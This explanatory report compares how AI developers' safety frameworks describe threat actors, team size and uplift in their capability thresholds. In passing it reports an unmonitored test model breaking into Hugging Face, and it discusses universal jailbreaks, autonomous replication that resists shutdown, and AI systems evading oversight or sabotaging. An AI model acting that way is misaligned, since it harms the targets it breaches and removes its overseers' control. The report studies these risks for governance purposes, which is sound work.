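# Individuals, Small Teams and Organizations in Frontier AI Capability Thresholds

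## Capability thresholds, threat actors and uplift

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to safeguards. It covers severe dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and AI that sharply speeds up AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers revise these documents often. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, the fifth version that year.

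The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic still calls its own voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that under California's law, SB 53, companies design and disclose their own risk practices and government bodies check their claims. Developers therefore still choose their own thresholds. California has not yet enacted a proposal to set baseline standards itself (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

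In practice, developers' written commitments are a loose guide to their conduct, since a developer can drop a commitment or take a precaution without one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Nine months later it paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

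### From threat model to safeguards

Most frameworks follow the same order: a threat model, then a threshold, then an evaluation, then safeguards.

A threat model describes one specific way an AI model might contribute to harm. A useful one specifies the actor, what stops them today, and which part of that obstacle the AI would remove. In Anthropic's account of new kinds of biological weapon, for example, the actor is a well-funded team and the obstacle is scarce expertise, because without the AI the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. OpenAI filters candidate risks before it sets thresholds for them. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that a risk qualifies for tracking if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

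A capability threshold is a level of model capability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines Google DeepMind's version, the Critical Capability Level, as a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. OpenAI has two thresholds, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for capabilities that could open unprecedented ones.

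Many thresholds define a capability by what a model would let a particular kind of user do. This user, the threshold actor, might be a science graduate or a funded laboratory team. Some thresholds have no such actor. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, so the number and skill of the people who gave it the task hardly matter.

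To evaluate whether a model has reached the threshold, developers use automated tests, expert assessments and sometimes uplift trials, which are experiments comparing people who have access to a model with people who do not. These evaluations seldom show clearly that a model has reached it. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would settle the question. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds to develop weapons. Anthropic called the decision precautionary, and it rested on much weaker evidence than a demonstration that such people had succeeded.

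Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), limiting who gets full access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and during development as well for a model at the Critical level. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

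On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest threshold in its framework. By September 1, further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Reaching the threshold changed the terms of the release as well as its timing, but OpenAI itself judged when it had done enough to release the model.

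### Uplift and its baseline

A capability threshold that specifies an actor depends on uplift, which is the increase in that actor's chance of causing harm with the model, compared with a stated baseline without it. Absolute uplift is the difference between the two chances, and relative uplift is their ratio.

Tax returns provide a harmless example, using invented numbers. An accountant gives three friends the same advice, spending one evening with each. The advice raises the chance of filing a correct return from 30% to 90% for the first friend, who is newly self-employed, from 98% to 99% for the second, a retired tax inspector, and from 1% to 2% for the third, who has lost all his receipts. The first friend gains 60 percentage points. The inspector gains only one point because she hardly needed help, and the third friend gains only one because advice could not replace his receipts. In relative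 terms, however, his chance has doubled, while the inspector's has barely changed.

How much uplift a model gives depends on who is using it. An expert may learn nothing from a model's explanation of her own field, while a beginner may learn a great deal and still fail for lack of money or a place to work. The frameworks also often use phrases such as "significantly more likely", which leave unclear whether the developer means the difference between two probabilities or their ratio.

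Evaluators need to define the baseline as carefully as the actor. It might be a world without any AI, a world with search engines and textbooks, or a world with every AI model already on sale. For its threshold on new kinds of weapon, Anthropic gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date helps evaluators detect gradual gains. If they compared each new model only with its latest rivals, each release might add too little to count, even if several years of releases together made a helpless actor capable.

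One reasonable objection is that a developer may prevent very little harm by withholding help that is freely available elsewhere, and the frameworks leave room for this argument. Anthropic calls it marginal risk analysis. When it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in its governance. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. These provisions concern whether a developer should proceed. They do not change how much more an actor can do than in 2023, so the two questions are better kept separate.

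People who investigate actual misuse use "uplift" somewhat differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses it to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and the investigators look at speed, scale and depth. They estimate uplift for past operations, whereas thresholds mostly concern harm that nobody has yet caused. In both cases, no one can observe the same actor making the same attempt with and without the model.

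### Number, skill and resources

Descriptions of threat actors tend to conflate the number of people, their knowledge, and their money, equipment and premises. Anthropic's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons specifies a basic technical background but not the number of people, and does not mention money. Its threshold for new kinds specifies a well-resourced team, and the policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. The second threshold therefore assumes more skill and money and replaces "individuals or groups" with a team, so readers cannot tell how much each change matters.

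Headcount, money and skill usually go together, because money pays for staff and staff bring skills. But a group of ten beginners with hardly any money looks more dangerous than a wealthy specialist working alone if judged by headcount, and less dangerous if judged by skill or money.

The specialist lacks time, help, and knowledge of neighboring fields. Money only partly makes up for this, since anyone he hires may ask what the work is for. The ten beginners have enough time and people, but none of them can tell a good plan from a bad one, and they have room for only a few failures. A model that explains things well would probably help the beginners more, while one that can work unattended for long stretches might help the specialist more, at least where the work happens on a computer. Calling one of these actors "more sophisticated" hides these differences, and an evaluator given only that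 description would not know whom to test.

Investigators used to take a similar shortcut, judging the kind of actor behind an operation by its quality. Anthropic now considers this unreliable in cybersecurity. Between December 2025 and August 2026, it disrupted operations in which a politically motivated hacker, several financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. The company selected its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such campaigns are, and the number of operators previously required is an estimate. Still, even a few such cases show that skilled work no longer implies a large team.

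### Individuals, small teams and organizations

Anthropic refers to "relatively small teams" without giving a number, and any exact cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. The actors are easier to define by how they work. Team size is the number of people knowingly working on the harmful project.

- An **individual** is one person working alone. He may buy goods or services from others, and he remains an individual as long as they do not know what he is doing.
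- A **small team** is a few people working together without an organization's hierarchy, facilities or permanent staff. Two brothers are a small team, and so are the ten beginners, though they are near the upper end.
- An **organization** is a lasting body with division of labour, funds and the ability to recruit. A state weapons program is one, and so is an established criminal group.

These definitions do not depend on skill. They depend on wealth only in that an organization needs some funds to last, and a small team may be richer than a struggling organization. A practical way to tell the two apart is to consider what would happen if the most knowledgeable member left. A small team might have to give up, whereas an organization could look for a replacement. An AI model does not count towards team size, however much of the work it does, because the aim is to assess how far it makes up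 for missing people.

Some cases are still hard to classify. Four members of a large extremist movement who plan something on their own are a small team if the movement gives them only ideas. If it pays for their premises and sends them a chemist, they are part of an organization, even if the five of them never meet anyone else in the movement.

The choice of threat actor determines who should take part in an evaluation and what resources they should have without the model. If the threshold actor is a single beginner, it makes sense to compare beginners working alone, with and without the model. If it is a small team, both groups in the comparison should work in teams, since colleagues already catch some of each other's mistakes and fill some of the gaps a model might fill. A trial of people working alone could therefore overstate what the model adds to a team, or understate it if the model's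 help is only useful to people who can divide up the work. Organizations are even harder to evaluate, because no developer can enrol a state weapons program in a trial and evaluators have to rely on expert judgement instead. When a model answers exam questions by itself, the test involves no actor, so evaluators have to assume one to interpret the score.

How strong safeguards need to be depends on who might try to defeat them. At its threshold for known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against individual users and relatively small teams, and take precautions against opportunistic theft of model weights. At the threshold for new kinds of weapon, it recommends defences that also hold against well-resourced and well-staffed actors, with security roughly at RAND Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protecting weights against theft by state-level adversaries.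 Anthropic recommends this higher standard for the whole industry but does not commit to meeting it alone. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the prospect of state-sponsored actors "with large teams devoted to bypassing our safeguards" as one reason for testing the company's own filters more aggressively. Such teams can keep trying after a lone user might have given up.

Preparing for the strongest actor in every case would be expensive and would also burden ordinary users. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to slow or stop some legitimate work at launch, including defensive cybersecurity work.

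The choice of actor also matters for screening people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, ending in April 2026. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. Anthropic's risk report concluded that many vendors could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", where "even" suggests that CB-1 is towards the less demanding end of the scale. Such vetting checks people one at a time, and may catch someone with known ties to a violent organization but miss a graduate with a clean record who is working alone.

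## What the frameworks say about the number of people

None of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks specifies a number of people. Some use a singular noun, such as OpenAI's "an expert". Others use a plural, which may only mean that many people could each do the same thing separately.

The companies usually accompany a threshold with a description of the harm they fear or a standard for their safeguards, and the attackers in these are often different from those in the threshold. OpenAI, for example, puts a threshold about help for novices beside a description of attacks by "non-state actors", a term that covers both a single person and an armed movement with thousands of members. A reader who quoted only one of these phrases could make the same framework seem to be about lone individuals or about organizations.

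### Anthropic

In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic sets its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons at models that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". In the same table row, it recommends that developers make a strong safety argument about a narrower set of people, "individual users and relatively small teams". The argument should rule out any significant rise in these people's chances of causing a catastrophe.

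The threshold refers to "groups", which can be any size, while the safety argument refers to "relatively small teams", and Anthropic doesn't say how large those can be. The threshold therefore covers forty science graduates working together, but the safety argument may not. This difference matters only if a model could help a large group without also helping small ones. If it helps both, the developer has to address the risk from small teams anyway, and most of the same safeguards would apply to the larger group.

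The word "users" adds a complication because a developer sees accounts, not teams. Four people might share one account, or one of them might use the model and pass the answers to the other three. In both cases the developer sees one user, but the team has four people. The safety argument also has to cover theft of the model's weights, and a thief who runs a copy on his own computers is not a user of Anthropic's services. A developer who studied accounts one by one would miss both the teams and the thief.

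The wording gets broader further down the table. For new kinds of weapon, the threshold actor is "a well-resourced team" and the safety argument covers "threat actors" in general. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, the argument should hold for every "user or team of users", including those backed by leading states. This covers everyone from a lone user to a government program, so team size no longer affects who is in scope at this level.

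For automated research, Anthropic also recommends that developers guard against malicious employees with the highest levels of access, using controls that apply even to the chief executive. Such an insider is one person, but may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products and may be able to modify the model itself. For this threat, access matters much more than the number of people, and more than skill or money.

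The description of the actor has also become more important since Anthropic restructured its policy. Earlier editions listed required controls for each safety level. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, and it now prefers to specify what sort of argument a developer should make and "what sorts of actors it should address". An evaluator could check whether a company had installed the listed controls without deciding who the attacker was, but now has to settle what "relatively small" means before judging whether the argument succeeds.

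#### Earlier versions

The first version of Anthropic's framework, in September 2023, did not specify who might use a model to make weapons. Its third safety level applied to any model that would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic added the phrase "individuals or groups" in version 2.0, in October 2024, when it also introduced capability thresholds as a separate concept. In an appendix, it assumed that these people had funding and up to a year to work, but it still did not specify how many there were.

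Anthropic's public summary of the same version, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), instead refers to "someone" with a basic technical background. The singular may only be a simplification for a shorter blog post, but Anthropic apparently thought of a lone person when explaining the threshold briefly. Testers who relied on the summary might therefore have left out teams.

In March 2025, version 2.1 added a higher threshold for moderately resourced state programs, but by version 3.4 that threshold referred to a "well-resourced team" instead. The threshold for known weapons kept the phrase "individuals or groups" throughout, but it now covers only chemical and biological weapons and no longer includes the note about funding and a one-year time frame. Anyone who designs a test from the July 2026 text alone has to choose the participants' budget and deadline as well as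 their number.

Version 2.2, from May 2025, concerned a different number, the number of people who might try. In it, Anthropic explained why its security standard for the weapons threshold did not need to protect against sophisticated insiders. It wrote that its threat models involve "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any question, than from theft of the weights.

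An example with invented numbers shows why the two routes differ. Suppose a universal jailbreak spreads to 100,000 people, and one in 10,000 of them attempts an attack. If each of those ten attempts has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. If thieves instead pass the model to a single, more capable group with a 5% chance of success, the expected number is 0.05. That is half as many, even though the group is five times as likely to succeed as each individual attacker. A smaller share of attackers or a much stronger group could reverse the result.

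A threshold about individuals can therefore cover a very large number of people who do not know each other, and safeguards have to work against all of them. Their number also gives a developer a reason to care about weak actors even when each is unlikely to succeed, regardless of team size.

### OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, defines a capability threshold as a description of what a model could help an unspecified "someone" do or could do on its own.

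At OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry, a model gives meaningful help to "'novice' actors" who want to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and measures the help against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons describes a similar background but covers groups as well as individuals, whereas OpenAI's definition applies to each novice separately.

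The next column of OpenAI's table describes the resulting harm as more likely and more frequent terror events by non-state actors. The columns are consistent because a terrorist organization has members with a basic technical background, and a model that helps each of them may help the organization. But a test of novices working alone would provide little evidence about the organization's chance of success.

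OpenAI's Critical level describes "an expert" who could use the model to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon instead describes a team that has money and trained staff but lacks a leading specialist. A model might save the expert months of work and still be unable to fill the specialist's role on the team. Conversely, a model that knows only what the expert knows might fill that role but be of little use to the expert. The two companies could therefore test the same model for help with new weapons and reach different answers without either making a mistake.

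In cybersecurity, OpenAI does not specify a threshold actor. A model reaches the High level if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A shortage of skilled staff is one such bottleneck. The threshold could therefore apply to a criminal gang that attacks many more victims without recruiting anyone, as well as to a beginner who carries out a first attack.

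In OpenAI's framework, the risk column for the Critical level in cybersecurity refers to catastrophe from "unilateral actors". A unilateral actor needs nobody else's agreement, so the term covers a lone hacker, a gang with one leader or a government. OpenAI seems to mean a small number of people, because the model would do most of the work, but does not state this.

Team size enters OpenAI's framework most directly through the rule that a tracked danger must be net new. OpenAI explains that the outcome must be impossible today at that scale, "by that threat actor", or for that cost without frontier AI. For example, if only organizations could carry out a certain attack in 2021 and a model then let one person do it, the outcome would be net new even though the attack was old. OpenAI therefore counts a fall in the number of people an attack requires as a new danger, but it does not include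 that number in its thresholds.

#### The 2023 beta and the coming rewrite

OpenAI's beta version of December 2023 already used "anyone" and "an expert", but with more steps between them. At the Medium level, which version 2 dropped, the model gave existing experts better help with known threats. At the High level, it enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat, or an expert to develop a new one. At the Critical level, it enabled anyone, with or without training, to create a known threat.

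Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dropped the untrained person and moved the expert with a new threat entirely to the Critical level. A model that could help people with no training would presumably also help those with some, so it would still reach the High level. But that ability alone would no longer put it at the Critical level, where the strictest requirements apply. OpenAI changed how much skill the actors have at each level, but described them one at a time in both versions.

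OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains to regulators how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under California's law. Its risk categories are cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework does not include manipulation among its tracked categories, and it lists nuclear and radiological dangers as areas for further research. The categories classify risks by the kind of harm, and none of their names indicates how many people would cause it.

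Any of this wording could soon change. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023. Its terms for people date from then too. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the High and Critical levels and the same three tracked categories.

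### Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines its threshold for CBRN weapons in terms of "low to medium resourced actors". A model reaches the threshold if it gives these actors enough uplift, compared with a world without generative AI, to add expected harm on a severe scale. The threshold doesn't specify how many people are involved or how skilled they are. Google's glossary defines models, thresholds and safeguards in some detail but doesn't define actors, so a reader can't tell whether "resourced" refers only to money or also to people.

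Google gives one clue when it explains its recommended security level. It argues that the actors in its threshold are unlikely to pose a threat of model weight theft at the level of "OC3 groups". The term comes from RAND, the research organization whose security scale Google uses. RAND compares an OC3 operation to roughly ten experienced security professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. Google's actors are presumably less capable than that at breaking into computers. This doesn't limit their number, though, because thirty people who know biology but nothing about hacking could also fall below the OC3 level.

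The recommended security is nevertheless meant to protect against stronger opponents, including insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". This makes sense because the people who steal a model may not be the ones who use it in an attack. A skilled criminal group with no interest in weapons might still sell or leak the model to someone who wants them. Developers who planned their security around the actor in the threshold would underestimate the people who could supply that actor with the model.

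Version 3.1 of Google's framework also introduced a lower CBRN threshold, called a Tracked Capability Level, with the same actors but a smaller harm, "significant but not severe". In Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons thresholds, the actor changes at the more demanding level. Keeping the actors the same makes Google's two levels easier to compare, since an evaluator can use the same participants and look only at what they could achieve. However, it leaves Google without a separate weapons threshold for well-funded teams, which may become dangerous before low-resourced actors do.

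Google's threshold for cyberattacks does not specify who the attacker is. To meet it, a model must provide enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google mentions well-resourced states only as actors that might steal such a model. Its exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation does not specify an attacker either, and refers only to the people whose beliefs and behavior the model changes.

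#### From persons to resources

Google's thresholds used to describe individuals. Version 1.0, in May 2024, had one biological threshold for a non-expert developing known threats and another for an expert developing new ones. It also had a cyber threshold for an amateur carrying out sophisticated attacks. Version 2.0, in February 2025, replaced the non-expert and the expert with "a low-resourced actor", and by version 3.0, in September 2025, this had become "low to medium resourced actors". Version 3.1 has no equivalent of the amateur.

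An "actor" can be a person or an organization, so the change let the threshold cover groups. It also took account of money, but it made the threshold harder to test. An evaluator can recruit non-experts by asking about their education. To recruit a "low to medium resourced actor", she would have to decide on a budget, a number of people and what they already know, and Google's text specifies none of these. Google relies on "reference scenarios" that may contain such details, but the framework does not describe the scenarios.

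Google's framework covers individual insiders only briefly. The company considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient, for now, against employees who might misuse a model that has reached one of its misuse thresholds. For models that have substantially accelerated AI development, it recommends a higher security level with measures to prevent "unilateral access", so that no employee could reach the weights alone.

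### Other developers

Other developers' 2025 frameworks also differed on this. Amazon came closest to specifying a single person. Its CBRN threshold concerned a non-expert, and for cyberattacks it gave the example of an individual with an undergraduate-level understanding of the subject. Meta referred to actors of low, moderate or high skill, and Microsoft to an actor, so neither distinguished a person from a group. xAI specified neither a person nor a group, because its main criterion was how often a model answered forbidden questions in tests.

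### Thresholds that need no human operator

Some thresholds describe what a model can do without a person's help. A few of these still involve a person who intends the harm and starts the model, while others don't require anyone to intend it.

Both parts of OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity cover cases where someone starts the model. The first part, on unknown flaws, requires the model to work "without human intervention". The second requires it to plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only "a high level desired goal". Someone has to supply that goal, so the smallest possible team is one person, who may need no technical skill.

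The Critical level for biology can similarly be met without an expert, by a model that could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Someone would have to connect such a model to tools and equipment, and would need to own the equipment or have access to it. The model could remove the need for skilled colleagues but not the need for a laboratory, which in practice might exclude most lone individuals.

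OpenAI's description of its Astra model is worded somewhat more loosely than the threshold, which says "without human intervention". OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". Unlike the threshold, this wording leaves room for a person who chooses the targets, corrects a mistake halfway through or decides when to stop. OpenAI may only have wanted a plainer phrase for general readers, but the difference matters because a model that still needed such a person would be more useful to a skilled attacker than to a beginner.

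OpenAI lists autonomous replication and adaptation as a research category, meaning a danger it studies but does not yet track. This is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources while committing seriously harmful crimes. The definition includes models that do this "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative", so it covers cases that need one malicious person and cases that need none.

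The first version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for autonomous replication that would have triggered stronger protections. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint", which led only to more testing and preparation. It had concluded that such abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require the stronger protections. The policy now has a row for misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that might act against the intentions of the people who run them. The row covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting effects on the risk of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors. The people in this row are potential victims of deception by the AI system, not threshold actors.

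Google's equivalent is its Stealth and Situational Awareness level. A model reaches this level when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google treated misalignment as exploratory until version 3.1. When explaining the reasons for protecting models that could automate AI research, Google also warns that access could give "an actor (or AI systems)" a fast route to much more powerful capabilities, wording that puts AI systems in the role normally given to a threat actor.

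Uplift cannot measure these dangers, because there is no attacker whose chance of success could rise. Vetting users does not help either. In the incident that contributed to OpenAI's rewrite, an unreleased model being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. People had set up the test, but if none of them intended the break-in, the number of human attackers was zero.

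OpenAI responded with new monitoring that checks every token (a small piece of text) the model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI now requires the monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for all models at least as capable as Sol. It might also catch a malicious employee using the model, but it would do nothing about an outsider who had stolen the weights and ran them elsewhere.

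### The wording compared

The last column gives the number of people the wording allows, even if the company meant something else. "None needed" means the danger could arise without anyone intending it.

| Framework and threshold | Date | Words used | Number of people stated or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4, known weapons | July 2026 | "individuals or groups" | One or more, with no upper limit |
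| The same row, safety argument | July 2026 | "individual users and relatively small teams" | From one to an unstated limit |
| Anthropic 3.4, new kinds of weapon | July 2026 | "a well-resourced team" | More than one |
| Anthropic 3.4, automated research, safety argument | July 2026 | "No user or team of users" | Any number |
| Anthropic 3.4, misaligned AI | July 2026 | No human actor | None needed |
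| Anthropic, public summary of version 2.0 | October 2024 | "someone" | One |
| OpenAI beta, CBRN | December 2023 | "anyone"; "an expert" | One is enough |
| OpenAI 2, biology and chemistry, High | April 2025 | "'novice' actors"; "anyone" | One is enough |
| The same row, description of harm | April 2025 | "non-state actors" | Any number outside a government |
| OpenAI 2, biology and chemistry, Critical | April 2025 | "an expert", or "without human intervention" | One, or someone to connect the equipment |
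| OpenAI 2, cybersecurity, High | April 2025 | No actor | Not stated |
| OpenAI 2, cybersecurity, Critical | April 2025 | "without human intervention", or only a goal | At most someone to set the goal |
| Google 1.0, biology | May 2024 | A non-expert; an expert | One |
| Google 3.1, CBRN | April 2026 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Not stated |
| Google 3.1, cyber | April 2026 | No actor | Not stated |
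| Google 3.1, stealth and situational awareness | April 2026 | No human actor | None needed |

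## What "individuals or groups" can mean

Anthropic's phrase "individuals or groups" is close to an industry standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared the frameworks of six of its members in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found slight variations on one core threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it gives "human individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise" much more help in acquiring, making or using biological weapons than other available resources do.

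The Forum then discusses several points that developers have not settled, including how much uplift is "significant", which baseline to use and how skilled the actors are, but not how many actors there are. Of the thresholds it reproduces for less skilled actors, Meta's comes closest to specifying a group size, because Meta's threat scenarios involved "small cells".

### Either, both, or whichever the assessor picks

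The word "or" allows three readings. On the *either* reading, a model reaches the threshold if it significantly helps lone individuals or if it significantly helps groups. On the *both* reading, it must significantly help both. On the *assessor's choice* reading, whoever runs the evaluation chooses to test for individuals or for groups, and that result alone determines whether the model reaches the threshold.

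Ordinary English has examples of all three meanings. If shops must report sales of fireworks to "children or drunks", one sale to a child is enough to require a report. A sign saying that a lift can carry "one wheelchair or four standing passengers" is true only if the lift can carry each load. If an office accepts "a passport or a driving licence", the applicant can choose which to show.

| Whom the model significantly helps | Either | Both | Assessor's choice |
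|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Individuals only | Met | Not met | Met if the assessor tests individuals |
| Groups only | Met | Not met | Met if the assessor tests groups |
| Individuals and groups | Met | Met | Met |

The readings give different results only for models that help one kind of actor and not the other. Two honest assessors who chose differently could reach opposite conclusions about such a model.

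The same row of Anthropic's table favors the "either" reading. Anthropic recommends a safety argument that covers individual users *and* relatively small teams, so the developer has to rule out a significant increase in risk from each. Showing that a model does not help "individuals or groups" also requires ruling out each under the "either" reading, but under the "both" reading the developer could stop after showing that one kind of actor gains nothing. This evidence is not conclusive, because the threshold describes what the model can do, while the safety argument concerns the risk that remains after safeguards. Still, it would be odd to expect safeguards to work against groups after ignoring groups when deciding whether safeguards were needed.

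The readings also differ in how much testing a developer must do to place a model below the threshold. The "either" reading requires reassuring evidence about both individuals and groups, while one reassuring result is enough under the other two. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds, which put the burden on the company to show that the danger was absent. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a reading that requires only one such result. It may also adopt the "assessor's choice" reading unintentionally by running one trial with one kind of participant.

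### Whose background has to be basic

An evaluator who decides to test a group still has to interpret "with basic technical backgrounds". The phrase may mean that no member is an expert, that the members' combined knowledge is basic, or that most members have only basic knowledge.

The four cases below show how these readings differ. In each, "basic" is an upper limit, because a model that can help people who know less than a graduate can presumably help graduates too.

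| Case | Every member | Combined knowledge | Typical member |
|---|---|---|---|
| One graduate | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Five graduates in one field | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Five graduates in five fields | Admitted | Depends on whether "basic" means shallow or narrow | Admitted |
| Four beginners and one doctor of biology | Not admitted | Not admitted | Admitted |

A lone graduate qualifies under any reading of "individuals or groups". Five graduates in the same field also qualify. Together they know little more than any one of them does, although they may remember different parts of the course and notice each other's mistakes.

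A group of five graduates in five different fields is harder to classify. Each has only a first degree, so their knowledge is basic in the sense of being shallow. But together they cover a range of subjects that hardly any single person covers, and a problem the biologist cannot solve may be routine for the engineer. An evaluator who judged the group by its combined range would not count its knowledge as basic.

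Whether the team with the doctor of biology qualifies depends on whether one looks at its most expert member or its typical one. Judged by its typical member, the team qualifies, since four of the five are beginners. Few people would defend this interpretation of the policy, but an evaluator could adopt it by accident, for example by describing participants by their average education.

Anthropic most likely means that every member of a group has only a basic background. Its example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and people hold degrees individually. When Anthropic explained the stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, it referred to "people with basic STEM backgrounds", which also attaches the background to each person. Anthropic was clearer in the October 2024 wording, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces. There it assumed attackers with "no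 initial specialized expertise", which excluded any team with a member who had a doctorate in biology. The July 2026 text no longer contains this note.

Under the every-member reading, the doctor's presence excludes her whole team from the threshold. If she left, the other four would be covered, although they would be less dangerous without her. Anthropic has a separate threshold for stronger teams, but it concerns new kinds of weapon and teams with millions of dollars. If the doctor's team has little money and wants a known weapon, neither threshold covers it.

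A model that significantly helped the doctor's team would often help graduates as well, and would reach the threshold because of them. Anthropic's recommended safety argument would then cover relatively small teams, whatever their education. So in practice the gap matters only for a model whose help is too technical for anyone without a doctorate. The Medium level in Microsoft's 2025 framework, as the Forum reproduces it, did cover that case, since it included a model that gave some help to an expert with a doctorate in developing a known threat.

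Suppose every member must have a basic background. On the "either" reading of "or", a model reaches the threshold if it significantly helps any one of the lone graduate, the five graduates in one field or the five in five fields. On the "both" reading, it must significantly help the lone graduate and at least one of the two groups. On the "assessor's choice" reading, the assessor can choose to test either the lone graduate or a group.

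An assessor who decides to consider groups rather than individuals must still choose between the two groups of graduates, and the results could differ. A model that explains engineering to biologists would be more useful to five biologists than to a group that already includes an engineer. The phrase "individuals or groups" does not specify how many members a group has or what they know.

### From one person to any group

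Evaluators could avoid many of these choices if a result for one person also applied to groups. It arguably does, because a group can always give all the work to its most capable member, and so can do anything with a model that this person could do alone.

As far as ability goes, it is roughly right that a model that enables an individual also enables a group. The group does need a suitable member, since a model that enables a chemistry graduate may be no use to five people with no chemistry training. A group can also fail where one person would have succeeded, because its members quarrel or reveal the plan. A model that enables a group may not enable an individual, because a group can divide up work that would overwhelm one person.

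If the thresholds were only about ability, the dispute over "or" would also be simpler. A model would be unlikely to enable individuals without also enabling comparable groups, so the threshold would be met once groups could succeed under the "either" reading, and once a lone person could under the "both" reading. Groups would usually become able first as models improved, so the "either" reading would just require safeguards earlier.

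Large uplift to an individual does not imply large uplift to a group. A stair-climbing trolley lets one person take a piano upstairs, but it makes little difference to four strong people who could already carry it. Similarly, a model might give a lone graduate knowledge that a group of graduates already had among them. The group could still do everything the graduate could do with the model, but the model would have contributed much less.

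The thresholds are at least partly about uplift. The Forum's consensus wording compares the model with "other available resources", and OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry requires "counterfactual" assistance, meaning help that changes the outcome. Anthropic's word "help" is less definite, but its recommended safety argument concerns people becoming more likely to cause harm. A group that could already have succeeded without a model is not much more likely to succeed with one.

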